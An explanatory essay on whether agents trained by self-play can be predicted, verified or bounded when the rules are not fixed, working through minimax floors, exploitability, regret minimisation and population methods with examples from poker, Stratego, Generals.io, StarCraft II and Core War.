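# Can agents trained by self-play be predicted, verified or bounded when the rules are not fixed?

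## What self-play is, and what it means to predict, verify or bound an agent

Self-play trains an artificial agent by having it compete against copies of itself, earlier versions of itself or closely related agents. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. Agents trained this way have outplayed top humans at chess, Go, poker and the video game Dota 2.

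Those games have rules that everyone knows and nobody can change. Wars, diplomatic crises and cyberattacks have no such rules, and the opponents in them adapt as they go. Whether anyone can say in advance how a self-play agent will behave in these settings, or how badly it could perform, depends on what "predict", "verify" and "bound" mean, and on which part of the rules is not fixed.

### The training loop

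A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed so far. In current systems, it is usually a neural network that takes in observations and outputs a probability for each available action.

An unusually plain example of self-play comes from Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two armies grow and fight on a grid, each seeing only the cells near its own, until one captures the other's base. Training starts from a network with random weights and runs like this:

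1. The same network controls both players and plays a large batch of games against itself.
2. At the end of each game the winner receives +1 and the loser −1. There are no points along the way for territory or troops.
3. For each action in the batch, the training program estimates an "advantage": how much better or worse things went after that action than the network's own forecast for the position.
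4. The program adjusts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. A cap limits how far one update can move the policy, and a small bonus for randomness keeps it from settling too early on a narrow repertoire.
5. The updated network takes both seats and the next batch begins.

In self-play, nobody supplies examples of good play. The opponent improves in step with the learner, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes this as a curriculum that runs from easy to hard. The Generals.io agent still needed help at the start, because two random players almost never find each other's base. The team therefore began with bases 2 to 6 cells apart and widened the gap in stages to 17 to 28 cells. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent topped the public ladder for ten consecutive weeks and beat the two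 strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

Self-play is decades old. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s, played nearly as well as the best human backgammon players after about 1.5 million games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that went from random play to superhuman chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

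### Floors, equilibria and exploitability

A two-player game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always exactly the other's loss. Write u(π, σ) for the average result of a player who uses policy π against an opponent who uses policy σ. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the standard definitions. The best response to π, written b(π), is the opponent policy that does best against it, and so makes u(π, σ) as low as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The minimax value V is the most that a player can secure whatever the opponent does:

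V = max over π of [ min over σ of u(π, σ) ]

In a two-player zero-sum game these ideas meet. A player who holds to an equilibrium policy gets at least V on average against every possible opponent, including one who knows the policy in full. Other policies fall short of that floor in the worst case, and exploitability measures by how much:

exploitability(π) = V − u(π, b(π))

Timbers and colleagues report the average of this gap over the two players.

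In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who chooses each throw at random with equal probability averages 0 against any opponent. No strategy can guarantee a higher average, so V is 0 and this uniform mixture has an exploitability of 0. If a player instead chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the opponent's best response is to play paper every round, which beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors. The player then averages −0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 a round, so the exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25.

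Guarding against every opponent is a different aim from exploiting a particular weak one. Choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability guarantees an average of 0, but it also never averages more. Against an opponent who always throws rock, it still averages 0, while always playing paper would win every round.

The same game shows why self-play can fail to approach an equilibrium. Suppose each new generation is a best response to the last one. Paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and then rock replaces scissors. Every generation beats its predecessor in every round, yet every generation has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. This happens because the game is non-transitive. Paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper loses to scissors. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that plain self-play against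 the latest version works well in transitive games but can cycle in non-transitive ones. A long record of wins over earlier versions is therefore weak evidence of a floor on an agent's performance.

Regret is a measure of another kind. It compares what a player earned over a series of rounds with what the best single fixed choice would have earned against the same opposing moves:

regret = (total for the best fixed action in hindsight) − (total the player actually got)

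If an opponent throws 50 rocks, 25 papers and 25 scissors in a hundred rounds, always playing paper would have won 50 rounds and lost 25, for a net score of 25. A player who broke even therefore has a regret of 25, or 0.25 per round. The calculation holds the opponent's moves fixed, although a live opponent facing constant paper would soon have switched to scissors.

Most real conflicts are general-sum, meaning the players' interests partly overlap and both can lose. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, given here with the jail terms that Zhang and colleagues use. Two suspects serve 2 years each if both lie and 7 each if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect serves 1 year and the other serves 8. Confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess and serve 7 years, even though they would serve only 2 each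 if both lied. In an equilibrium of such a game, no player can gain by deviating alone, but the outcome need not be good for anyone.

### Predicting, verifying and bounding

Predicting an agent can mean forecasting its actions or forecasting their result, and the second is sometimes much easier. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. Likewise, a weak chess player cannot guess Kasparov's moves but can safely bet on him to win. A commenter on the essay replies that this is no mystery, since anyone with a thermostat can predict tomorrow's room temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on.

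Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia-style article on reasoning about agents cleverer than oneself, describes a thought experiment in which you assign a probability to each move the chess computer Deep Blue might make, and a second player draws its moves at random from those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the imitation. A forecast of results can therefore include knowledge that a forecast of moves lacks, namely that the agent has a certain aim and is good at reaching it. The rules of chess define what counts as winning, and this kind of prediction has much less basis where nobody has settled that.

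Verifying means proving that a policy has some stated property. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) gives the example of a boat controlled by a neural network, which must never choose to move left from any state in a certain region near the coastline. If S is the region, R(S) the set of all outputs the network produces from states in S, and Y the set of allowed outputs, the verifier has to show that R(S) lies inside Y. Test runs cannot prove this, because they sample only a few of the region's infinitely many states. The problem is NP-complete for neural networks, so the worst-case running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

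Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, sort the available methods partly by whether they are formal or probabilistic, and partly by whether they cover one step or many. The number of steps matters a good deal for conflicts. An engineer needs only the network to prove that the boat never steers left near the shore, but proving that it never runs aground also requires a model of the currents and of anybody who might be trying to push it ashore.

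Bounding an agent means setting a limit that holds without predicting what the agent will do. The limit can be a floor on the agent's results, such as the minimax value for an equilibrium policy, or a ceiling on its effects. A safety filter is a separate mechanism that overrides any action that would take the system out of a set of states its engineers know to be safe. On the boat, it would turn the helm away from the rocks whatever the network had chosen.

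An agent can have one of these properties without the others. Someone with a complete copy of a uniform rock-paper-scissors player cannot predict its next throw if the randomness is genuine, but can be certain of its lowest possible expected score. A program that always throws rock is perfectly predictable and trivial to verify, but an opponent can beat it every time by throwing paper. A boat that provably never turns left near the coast may still navigate very badly.

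### What "no fixed rules" can mean

The mildest case is a game whose rules are fixed but unknown to the agent, which has to infer them from experience. MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go this way. However, it could play practice games that always followed the true rules, which an army cannot do against an enemy it has never fought.

Fixed rules can also allow more strategies than anyone could list. Go has roughly 10^170 positions, so nobody can compute a best response to a Go policy by going through every position, even though one exists. Language allows even more possibilities, and developers now train language models by self-play. *SPADE* (2026) lists as one difficulty that the "environment" becomes open-ended language. In a negotiation, for example, a few conventions settle who speaks when, but a move can be any sentence.

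One response is to train agents on many sets of rules. For *GameSmith* (2026), a language model wrote new two-player zero-sum games, which the developers expanded into 336 variants for self-play training, some with altered rules. These games are still closed, because the model wrote them inside templates with fixed code for rewards, observations and hidden information. Training on this variety may well help an agent cope with unfamiliar rules, but it does not give the agent practice with rules that change during a game.

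A harder case is a game in which players can gain new actions, as when an attacker finds a software flaw that no defender had thought of, or a state fields a weapon that its rival never considered. The minimum in the formula for V is taken over a list of opponent policies, and new actions add policies to that list. For example, some children play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth throw, the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. The uniform mixture of the three old throws has a floor of 0 in the original game, but against an opponent who always throws the well, it loses two rounds in three and wins the third, an average of −1/3.

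Lastly, a human or a machine may decide what the rules are during play. Wargame umpires do this when a player tries something the manual doesn't cover. Even in Go, the result can depend on who or what scores the game. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) shows a final position that human players would have agreed to score as a win for the program KataGo, but that an automatic scoring rule awarded to its opponent. Changing the adjudicator after training therefore changes, in effect, the game the agent is playing.

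Opponents who change while they play are a separate difficulty because they make the environment non-stationary for each learner, so an action that worked last week may fail today. In a fixed zero-sum game, the minimax floor covers this, because the minimum is taken over all opponents, including those who study the agent and adjust. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports, for example, that Ataraxos kept its policy unchanged through a 20-game series against the most decorated human Stratego player, who was free to adapt, and won 15–1 with 4 draws. But the floor applies to a particular policy. An agent that keeps learning during the conflict replaces its policy with every update, and anything proved about the old policy may not hold for the new one.

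### Five views

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what self-play can offer once the rules loosen. Five views recur:

- Self-play, done properly in a two-player zero-sum game, approaches a policy with a floor against every opponent, and that floor is the best protection available against an adversary nobody can predict.
- Robustness comes from variety, so an agent that has trained against a large and changing population of opponents will cope with strangers, and perhaps with unfamiliar games.
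- Strong self-play agents keep weaknesses that a determined adversary can find, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) with an opponent that beats a superhuman program and loses to amateurs.
- Every guarantee from game theory concerns a fully specified game, and it lapses when the actions, the payoffs or the adjudicator can change.
- Since nobody can fully predict or verify the policy itself, the dependable limits have to come from outside it, through filters, restricted powers and human control.

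## The case that self-play yields a guarantee against every opponent

The equilibrium view starts from the difficulty of planning against an intelligent opponent. To choose the policy with the best expected result, you need to know who the opponent is, or at least how likely each kind of opponent is. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, note that this distribution may be infeasible to find and may not even exist. Planning is harder still against an opponent that adapts, because a forecast of its behaviour goes out of date as soon as it reacts to you.

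People who hold this view conclude that, in a two-player zero-sum game, you should look for a policy that secures the minimax value V rather than try to forecast the opponent's counter-strategy, because V is already calculated against the most damaging one.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose a patrol watches one of two roads each night, and a smuggler picks one to drive down. He gets 3 truckloads through if he takes the main road and it is unwatched, 1 if he takes the back track and it is unwatched, and none if the patrol is watching the road he picks. The patrol loses whatever the smuggler gains, so the game is zero-sum.

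If the patrol always watches the same road and the smuggler knows which, its best choice is the main road, and 1 truckload a night gets through on the track. The patrol can do better by randomising. If it watches the main road with probability p, the smuggler expects to get 3(1 − p) truckloads through on the main road or p on the track. These are equal at p = 3/4, and he then averages 0.75 truckloads a night however he chooses between the roads.

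The smuggler can do the same calculation from his side. If he takes the main road a quarter of the time, he averages 0.75 truckloads whatever the patrol does. The two numbers had to match. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game

max over π of [ min over σ of u(π, σ) ] = min over σ of [ max over π of u(π, σ) ] = V

The left-hand side is what you can secure if the opponent learns your policy before choosing its own, and the right-hand side is what you can secure if you learn the opponent's policy first. Learning a policy here means learning its probabilities, not the action drawn from them. Since the two sides are equal, the patrol loses nothing by publishing its probabilities, and it would gain nothing by learning the smuggler's if he plays optimally.

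A patrol that decides by rolling a die is unpredictable from night to night, but its worst-case average result is known, as it is for the uniform rock-paper-scissors player. Proving that an agent plays an equilibrium strategy would not show how it plays a particular hand of cards either, because a game can have several equilibria with different strategies, though in a zero-sum game they all have the same value.

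The floor is an average, though. When both sides play their equilibrium policies, the smuggler gets 3 truckloads through on one night in sixteen. A patrol that goes out every night can accept that, but a state that expects to fight one war has much less reason to be reassured by a good average.

### How self-play can reach an equilibrium

The oldest method is fictitious play, which dates from 1951. Each new policy is a best response to the average of all the earlier ones, where plain self-play would respond only to the latest. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock and breaking ties in favour of a change, the first ten throws are:

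rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper

The average is now 4 parts rock, 3 parts paper and 3 parts scissors. An opponent's best reply is to play paper every time, which gains only 0.1 a round, so the average has an exploitability of 0.1. The latest policy always plays paper and loses every round to scissors, so its exploitability is still 1. As play continues, the exploitability of the average tends to zero. But fictitious play can need a great many rounds, and in a large game finding each best response is a reinforcement learning problem in itself, as Rudolph and colleagues point out.

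Regret minimisation avoids the best responses. A simple version, regret matching, works like this for a single decision:

1. After each round, the learner works out how much more or less each action would have earned than what it actually got.
2. It adds these differences to a running total for each action.
3. In the next round it chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to the totals.

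The learner's total regret then grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does.

When two such learners play each other, their average policies approach an equilibrium. To prove this, suppose they play T rounds with policies π₁ … π_T and σ₁ … σ_T, the first player's average result is A, and each player's average regret is at most e. Let π̄ be the first player's average policy, which means picking one of π₁ … π_T at random before a game and using it until the end. Let σ̄ be the second player's average policy, defined in the same way.

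1. No fixed policy would have earned the first player more than A + e on average. Facing σ₁ … σ_T in turn gives the same average as facing σ̄, so max over π of u(π, σ̄) ≤ A + e.
2. The second player wants u to be low, and no fixed policy would have pushed it below A − e. So min over σ of u(π̄, σ) ≥ A − e.
3. Subtracting gives max over π of u(π, σ̄) − min over σ of u(π̄, σ) ≤ 2e.
4. The result when the two averages meet, u(π̄, σ̄), lies between those two quantities. So neither player can gain more than 2e by deviating, which makes the pair a 2e-equilibrium.

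V lies between the same two quantities, so the exploitabilities of the two average policies sum to at most 2e. If each learner's regret averages 0.01 a round, neither average policy can fall more than 0.02 below its floor. Neither learner needs a model of the other.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) extends the idea to games such as poker. It keeps separate regret totals for every situation a player can tell apart, such as a particular hand after a particular series of bets. Together, these local regrets bound the regret for the whole game.

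### Why the latest policy can cycle, and how to damp it

The proof applies to the average policies and gives no bound on how bad the final pair can be. The training loop described for Generals.io changes a policy in small steps, but without some form of damping, small steps can cycle too. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player leans towards rock, the other drifts towards paper, the first then drifts towards scissors, and the pair circle the uniform mixture without settling on it. Their average play over a full cycle can be close to uniform even though neither player ever plays the uniform mixture.

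To play the average policy with neural networks, you would have to store thousands of old versions and draw one at random before each game. Developers would much rather use the last network they trained.

Regularisation, which here means an added penalty that discourages extreme policies, makes that more reasonable. Rudolph and colleagues give the update rule of one such method, magnetic mirror descent. The next policy is the π that maximises

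(expected value of π's actions) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, current policy)

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The α term pulls the policy towards a fixed "magnet" ρ, often the policy that picks every action with equal probability. The η term limits the size of each step. The pull towards the magnet damps the circling, so the policies spiral inwards.

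However, they settle away from the equilibrium. In the smuggling game with α = 1 and a uniform magnet, the smuggler takes the main road about 51% of the time instead of 25%, and a patrol that knows this can hold him to 0.49 truckloads instead of 0.75. With α = 0.1, he takes it 28% of the time and is guaranteed 0.72. Developers therefore start with strong regularisation and weaken it during training.

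The theory for this kind of training is newer and weaker than the theory for averages. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved that a policy gradient method in self-play converges to a regularised equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means that the best policy produced during training gets close to that equilibrium, though it may not be the last one. In practice, policy gradients have compared well with other methods. Rudolph and colleagues ran 7,000 training runs on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, and found that methods built on fictitious play or CFR did no better than well-tuned policy gradients.

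### Poker, where someone has calculated the floor

The best evidence for the equilibrium view comes from heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a cap on raises. In January 2015, a team at the University of Alberta announced that it had "essentially" solved the game. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives an extended account. The game has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points. A variant of CFR ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days and worked through the entire game 1,579 times.

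The resulting policy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the unit of stakes). To show how small that is, the team imagined someone playing the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Over those roughly 61 million hands, this person could expect to win about 60,000 big blinds. But the standard deviation due to luck would be about 39,000 big blinds, so they would still have at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

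The team got the exploitability figure by calculating the best response to Cepheus over the whole game. Cepheus's guarantee depends on this calculation rather than on any theorem about training. The proof covers the average policy, but the team used the latest policy because they measured the average and found it more exploitable.

The calculation also narrows the range for V. With perfect play, the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so a perfect player in the other seat still loses that much. The guaranteed minimum can therefore be a loss when the game favours the opponent. Players break even here only because they take turns as dealer.

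But equilibrium play is less passive in poker than in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent's bad habits do them no harm. A bad call or fold loses money to Cepheus even though Cepheus does not adjust its play to exploit anyone. Visitors to the team's website played more than 3.5 million hands against it over two years and lost about 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Many were casual players, but among those who had played at least 500 hands, the top fifth still lost 87 thousandths per hand. Professionals commonly use 50 thousandths per hand as a benchmark for what they hope to win from a weaker opponent.

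### Stratego and Generals.io, where the evidence is match results

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, with more than 10^33 possible configurations. Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos to play it using regularised self-play, shrinking both the regularisation and the step size over time. When they weakened the regularisation too fast, the policy improved quickly at first but then lost its randomness, which often made it easy to exploit. The final run took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000 in computing.

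Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, 15–1 in a series that was closer to a search for weaknesses than most exhibition matches are. The 20 games were spread over three weeks so that he could prepare between them, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this arrangement a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees in a public demonstration at the 2025 world championship. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

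The record of an earlier program shows why test design matters. DeepNash, which DeepMind also trained by regularised self-play, won 42 of 50 games on a Stratego website in 2022. Sokota and colleagues point out that its opponents there were far below the top level. Those opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Niemeijer.

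Niemeijer also played a longer series against a related program for Barrage, a variant with 8 pieces a side. He lost narrowly to the network alone over 50 games, with 21 wins, 26 losses and 3 draws. He then played 50 games against a version that also searched ahead and did worse, with 14 wins, 31 losses and 5 draws, although it chose its starting layouts in the same way and he had already had 50 games to study them.

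The Generals.io agent has the larger sample. Straka and colleagues put one fixed version on the public ladder for two months, where it won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It won about 70% of its games against humans rated 100 or more, the top band. It had a 189–67 record against the player the community regards as the best of all time.

The training was simpler than for Ataraxos. The team kept a bonus for randomness and a cap on each update but left out the η penalty, and training remained stable. They used a different kind of averaging from the one in the proof. The deployed network's weights are a running average over roughly the last thousand updates. From early in training onwards, this averaged network was rated on average 65 points above the latest one, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games between them. But a network with averaged weights is a single new policy that may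 behave unlike any mixture of the old ones, so the 2e bound does not apply to it.

### What a winning record leaves open

Generals.io and Stratego give the two sides equal chances, so an equilibrium player is guaranteed only an even score in the long run and will lose many individual games. The 67 losses to one human are therefore not evidence against this floor. To show that the floor is broken, an opponent would have to win more than half its games over a long series, and none of the top humans in these tests came close.

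But a floor is an agent's worst result over all possible opponents, and people test only the strategies they think of. Hyperborean 2009, an earlier Alberta poker program, lost only 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the nearly perfect Cepheus, but it loses 441 thousandths per hand to its best response, the strategy that does best against it. The next year's version lost 11 thousandths to Cepheus and loses 135 to its best response. Bowling and colleagues take this as a sign that it is hard to judge a strategy by its competition results alone.

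Neither Sokota and colleagues nor Straka and colleagues report an exploitability figure for their agents. Straka and colleagues estimate from their results that an opponent would need a rating of about 132 to win half its games against their agent, while the best human it faced had a peak rating of 109. That is reassuring only if skill can be measured on a single scale. In a non-transitive game, a policy with a very poor rating could still beat the agent.

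An experiment with Ataraxos, one of the best self-play agents, shows that planning against itself can make an agent play worse against others. Before each move, the program plays out possible continuations using its own network for both players, and a penalty keeps the chosen move close to what the network would have done without search. This search raised the program's rating from 2095 to 2218 with the penalty, but lowered it to 1733 without the penalty. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search without the penalty had overfitted to quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

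Finally, the floor applies only to the game as modelled, with two players and exactly opposed interests. It is worth much less when interests are partly shared. Even in Stratego, the modelled game differed slightly from the one played. Ataraxos trained under a rule that declared a draw after 100 moves without a battle, while the site that hosted the match used 200. Training with the 200-move rule had given worse results, and the difference did no visible harm, but a proof about the 100-move game would not have covered the match.

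To rule out errors of this kind, Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 recorded games through their simulator, and it matched the site's own engine on every cell after every turn. They left out games from two weekends when the site had added lookouts and tunnels to the map. For a war or a cyberattack, nobody has an official engine to compare a simulator with. Sokota and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

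## The case that varied opponents produce general robustness

No simulator covers everything an agent may meet, so some researchers care less about reaching an exact equilibrium than about how many different opponents an agent has faced. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) treat equilibrium play as the conservative way to play against an unknown opponent. They prefer to train a population of agents that together have mastered all the main strategies in a game.

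### When beating the latest version is not progress

Suppose every agent has a skill rating f. A game is transitive if the result between any two agents depends only on the difference in their ratings:

u(π, σ) = f(π) − f(σ)

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that symmetric zero-sum games between trained agents split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, whatever helps an agent against one opponent helps it against all of them, so it makes no difference which opponent it trains against. In a purely cyclic game, each agent's results average zero over all possible opponents, so its wins against some are offset by losses to others.

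For example, suppose three agents have ratings A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, and a cycle gives A an extra c points against B, B an extra c against C, and C an extra c against A. If c is 1, A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2 and A beats C by 1, so the ratings still put them in the right order. If c is 3, A beats B by 4 and B beats C by 4, but C beats A by 1. Self-play could then replace A with C, C with B and B with A forever, and each new agent would beat the one before.

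So plain self-play can work well in a game with cycles if the cycles are small compared with the differences in skill. Their relative size may depend on how good the players already are.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people enjoy share the shape of a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles at that level. The shape is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everybody. It is widest at middling skill, where many styles are viable and each has its counter, and it narrows again towards the best play. They reason that people abandon a game if practice doesn't make them better or if there is only one sensible way to play it.

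The middle can be very large. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, using a deliberately artificial construction. Each player first spells out an identity number by placing stones on its own half of the board. Both then look up the two numbers in a prearranged table, and the player listed as the loser resigns. Because the table can be filled in arbitrarily, it can make each number beat the next and the last beat the first. No human would play this way, but Czarnecki and colleagues suspect that learning algorithms are more vulnerable to cycles than humans are.

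The case for populations is easiest to see in a simplified game whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose the population contains every strategy in some layer, and you admit a newcomer only if it beats all the current members. The newcomer must then come from a higher layer. A strategy from a lower layer would lose to those members, and one from the same layer would have to beat itself, which is impossible. If the population is smaller than the layer, this isn't guaranteed, since a newcomer may beat every member but lose to a strategy the population lacks.

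To test this, the team sampled roughly 1,000 agents, mostly search programs of different strengths, for each of several games. They then ran a simple learner that kept replacing the oldest member of its population. Small populations cycled among strategies, but those above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost every real-world game the team tried.

But Czarnecki and colleagues concede that there is no simple way to find the critical size without searching the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could just solve the game. Their theorem also requires a game that narrows at the top, and some games don't. In Colonel Blotto, for example, two players divide a fixed budget among several areas, and whoever puts more into an area wins it. This game never narrows because the number of strategies a player must mix keeps growing as play improves.

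Blotto is worrying because dividing limited forces among several fronts looks more like war than chess does. The spinning-top argument relies on people choosing games that reward practice and allow variety. Nobody chose wars or cyberattacks for those qualities, so the argument gives no reason to expect them to have a spinning-top shape.

### Growing a population with PSRO

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a general recipe for building a population. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it after finding that agents trained side by side can overfit to each other. It works like this:

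1. Give each player one policy that acts at random.
2. Play the policies against one another in simulation and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which a "move" is the choice of a whole policy, and work out a probability for each policy. These probabilities are the meta-strategy.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the meta-strategy.
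5. Add the new policy to the population, fill in its entries in the table and return to step 3.

Training methods differ mostly in step 3. If you put all the probability on the latest policy, training cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors. Equal probabilities give fictitious play. Using an equilibrium of the table gives an older method called double oracle. It is certain to reach an equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game if every response is exact, though it may have to add every strategy first.

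In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starting from rock first adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the algorithm adds scissors next. The table now contains all three throws, and its equilibrium is to play each with equal probability. No throw has a positive expected payoff against that mixture, so the process stops.

Suppose the game adds a fourth throw, the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. Against the old mixture, the well wins more often than it loses, so another pass of the loop adds it. The new equilibrium is an equal mixture of paper, scissors and well, and rock drops out. A population method can therefore adapt to a new action, but only after someone has put that action into the simulator.

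Lanctot and colleagues also criticize training only against an equilibrium. An equilibrium opponent never enters some parts of the game, so the learner gets no practice in them and may play badly when a weaker or more unusual opponent leads it there. They therefore keep a minimum probability on every policy in the population, including the bad ones.

Balduzzi and colleagues went further and trained each agent against the opponents it already beat, to sharpen its strengths. They argue that training rock to do better against paper would only make it more like scissors, which leaves the population less varied. In Blotto, their method produced a stronger population than two other versions of PSRO given the same number of training steps, and the final agent from plain self-play came last. However, the full set of agents that self-play produced along the way did slightly better than those two other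 versions, so much of the benefit may come from keeping old opponents.

More variety isn't automatically better, either. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) criticises methods that try to widen the range of results a population can produce, because a population can become more diverse by that measure and also more exploitable. A population also can't reveal a cycle if it lacks some of the strategies in it. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that someone who had only seen rock and paper would conclude that paper was simply better.

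### AlphaStar's league

The largest test of this approach in a game is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built for the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only what is near their own units. Each player chooses one of three "races" with different units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the program has about 10^26 possible actions at each step.

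Random exploration would almost never discover a good plan in a game this large, so the first networks learned by imitating recordings of human games. Imitation alone put them above 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning followed, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. In the spinning-top picture, imitation starts the agents high up, where fewer cycles should remain.

The team had found that even fictitious play was not enough to produce strong agents. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the solution to practising with a friend who isn't trying to become the best player, only to expose your flaws. The league had twelve learning agents in three roles:

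- Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They played themselves and past members of the league, and met the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
- Three main exploiters played only the current main agents. A trick that worked against a main agent was enough, even if it would fail against everyone else.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

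Every agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league, where the others could play against it. The program also reset the exploiters from time to time so that they would look for new weaknesses. After 44 days the league contained almost 900 players.

The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server. As league training went on, the main exploiters did worse, and the main agents did better against held-out test opponents that had learned particular human strategies. Both results suggest that the main agents had become harder to beat with unfamiliar strategies. In smaller experiments, agents trained by plain self-play also reached a high rating but were more likely to forget how to beat their past versions.

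But the human opponents had little chance to study AlphaStar. It played under anonymous accounts, and the final version of each agent played just 30 rated games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported exploiters that were much better at finding weaknesses than the ones used to train AlphaStar. So when an exploiter stops winning, the main agent may still have weaknesses that the exploiter failed to find.

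### Digital Red Queen

StarCraft has many possible actions, but its designers fixed them in advance. Core War, a programming game from 1984, is more open. Players write short programs called warriors, and a simulator loads them into a shared memory of 8,000 cells and runs them in turn, one instruction at a time. A warrior wins by making its rivals crash. It can fill the memory with instructions that crash any program that runs them, copy itself to many places, or search for a rival and attack it. Code and data occupy the same memory, so programs can overwrite themselves as well as one another. The game is Turing-complete, so a warrior could carry out any computation with enough memory and time. It also follows that no general method can decide what every such program will do.

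Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running just to stay where she is. The outer loop is short:

1. Start with one warrior.
2. Evolve a new warrior that does as well as possible in a battle with all the earlier champions at once.
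3. Freeze the winner, add it to the list and repeat.

The score in step 2 rewards both survival and killing. At each moment the living warriors share a fixed number of points, so each earns more when fewer are left. The search keeps a grid of different kinds of program, sorted by how many parallel threads they start and how much memory they touch. It picks a program from the grid, has the language model modify it, runs the result and keeps it if it beats the program already in its square. The search did worse with a single slot instead of the grid, especially in later rounds.

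The first experiment ran only one round, with a single human-written warrior as the target, and was repeated for 294 human warriors. A program the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% of the human warriors on average. For 96.3% of the human warriors, at least one evolved specialist won or tied. But the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of them, so most had learned to beat their target and little else.

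The team then ran the full loop 96 times from different starting warriors and tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written programs they had not faced during evolution. A champion's "generality" is the share of these programs it beats or ties. Average generality rose over the rounds, even though the champions had trained only against their own predecessors. One of the better warriors beat or tied about 85% of the programs.

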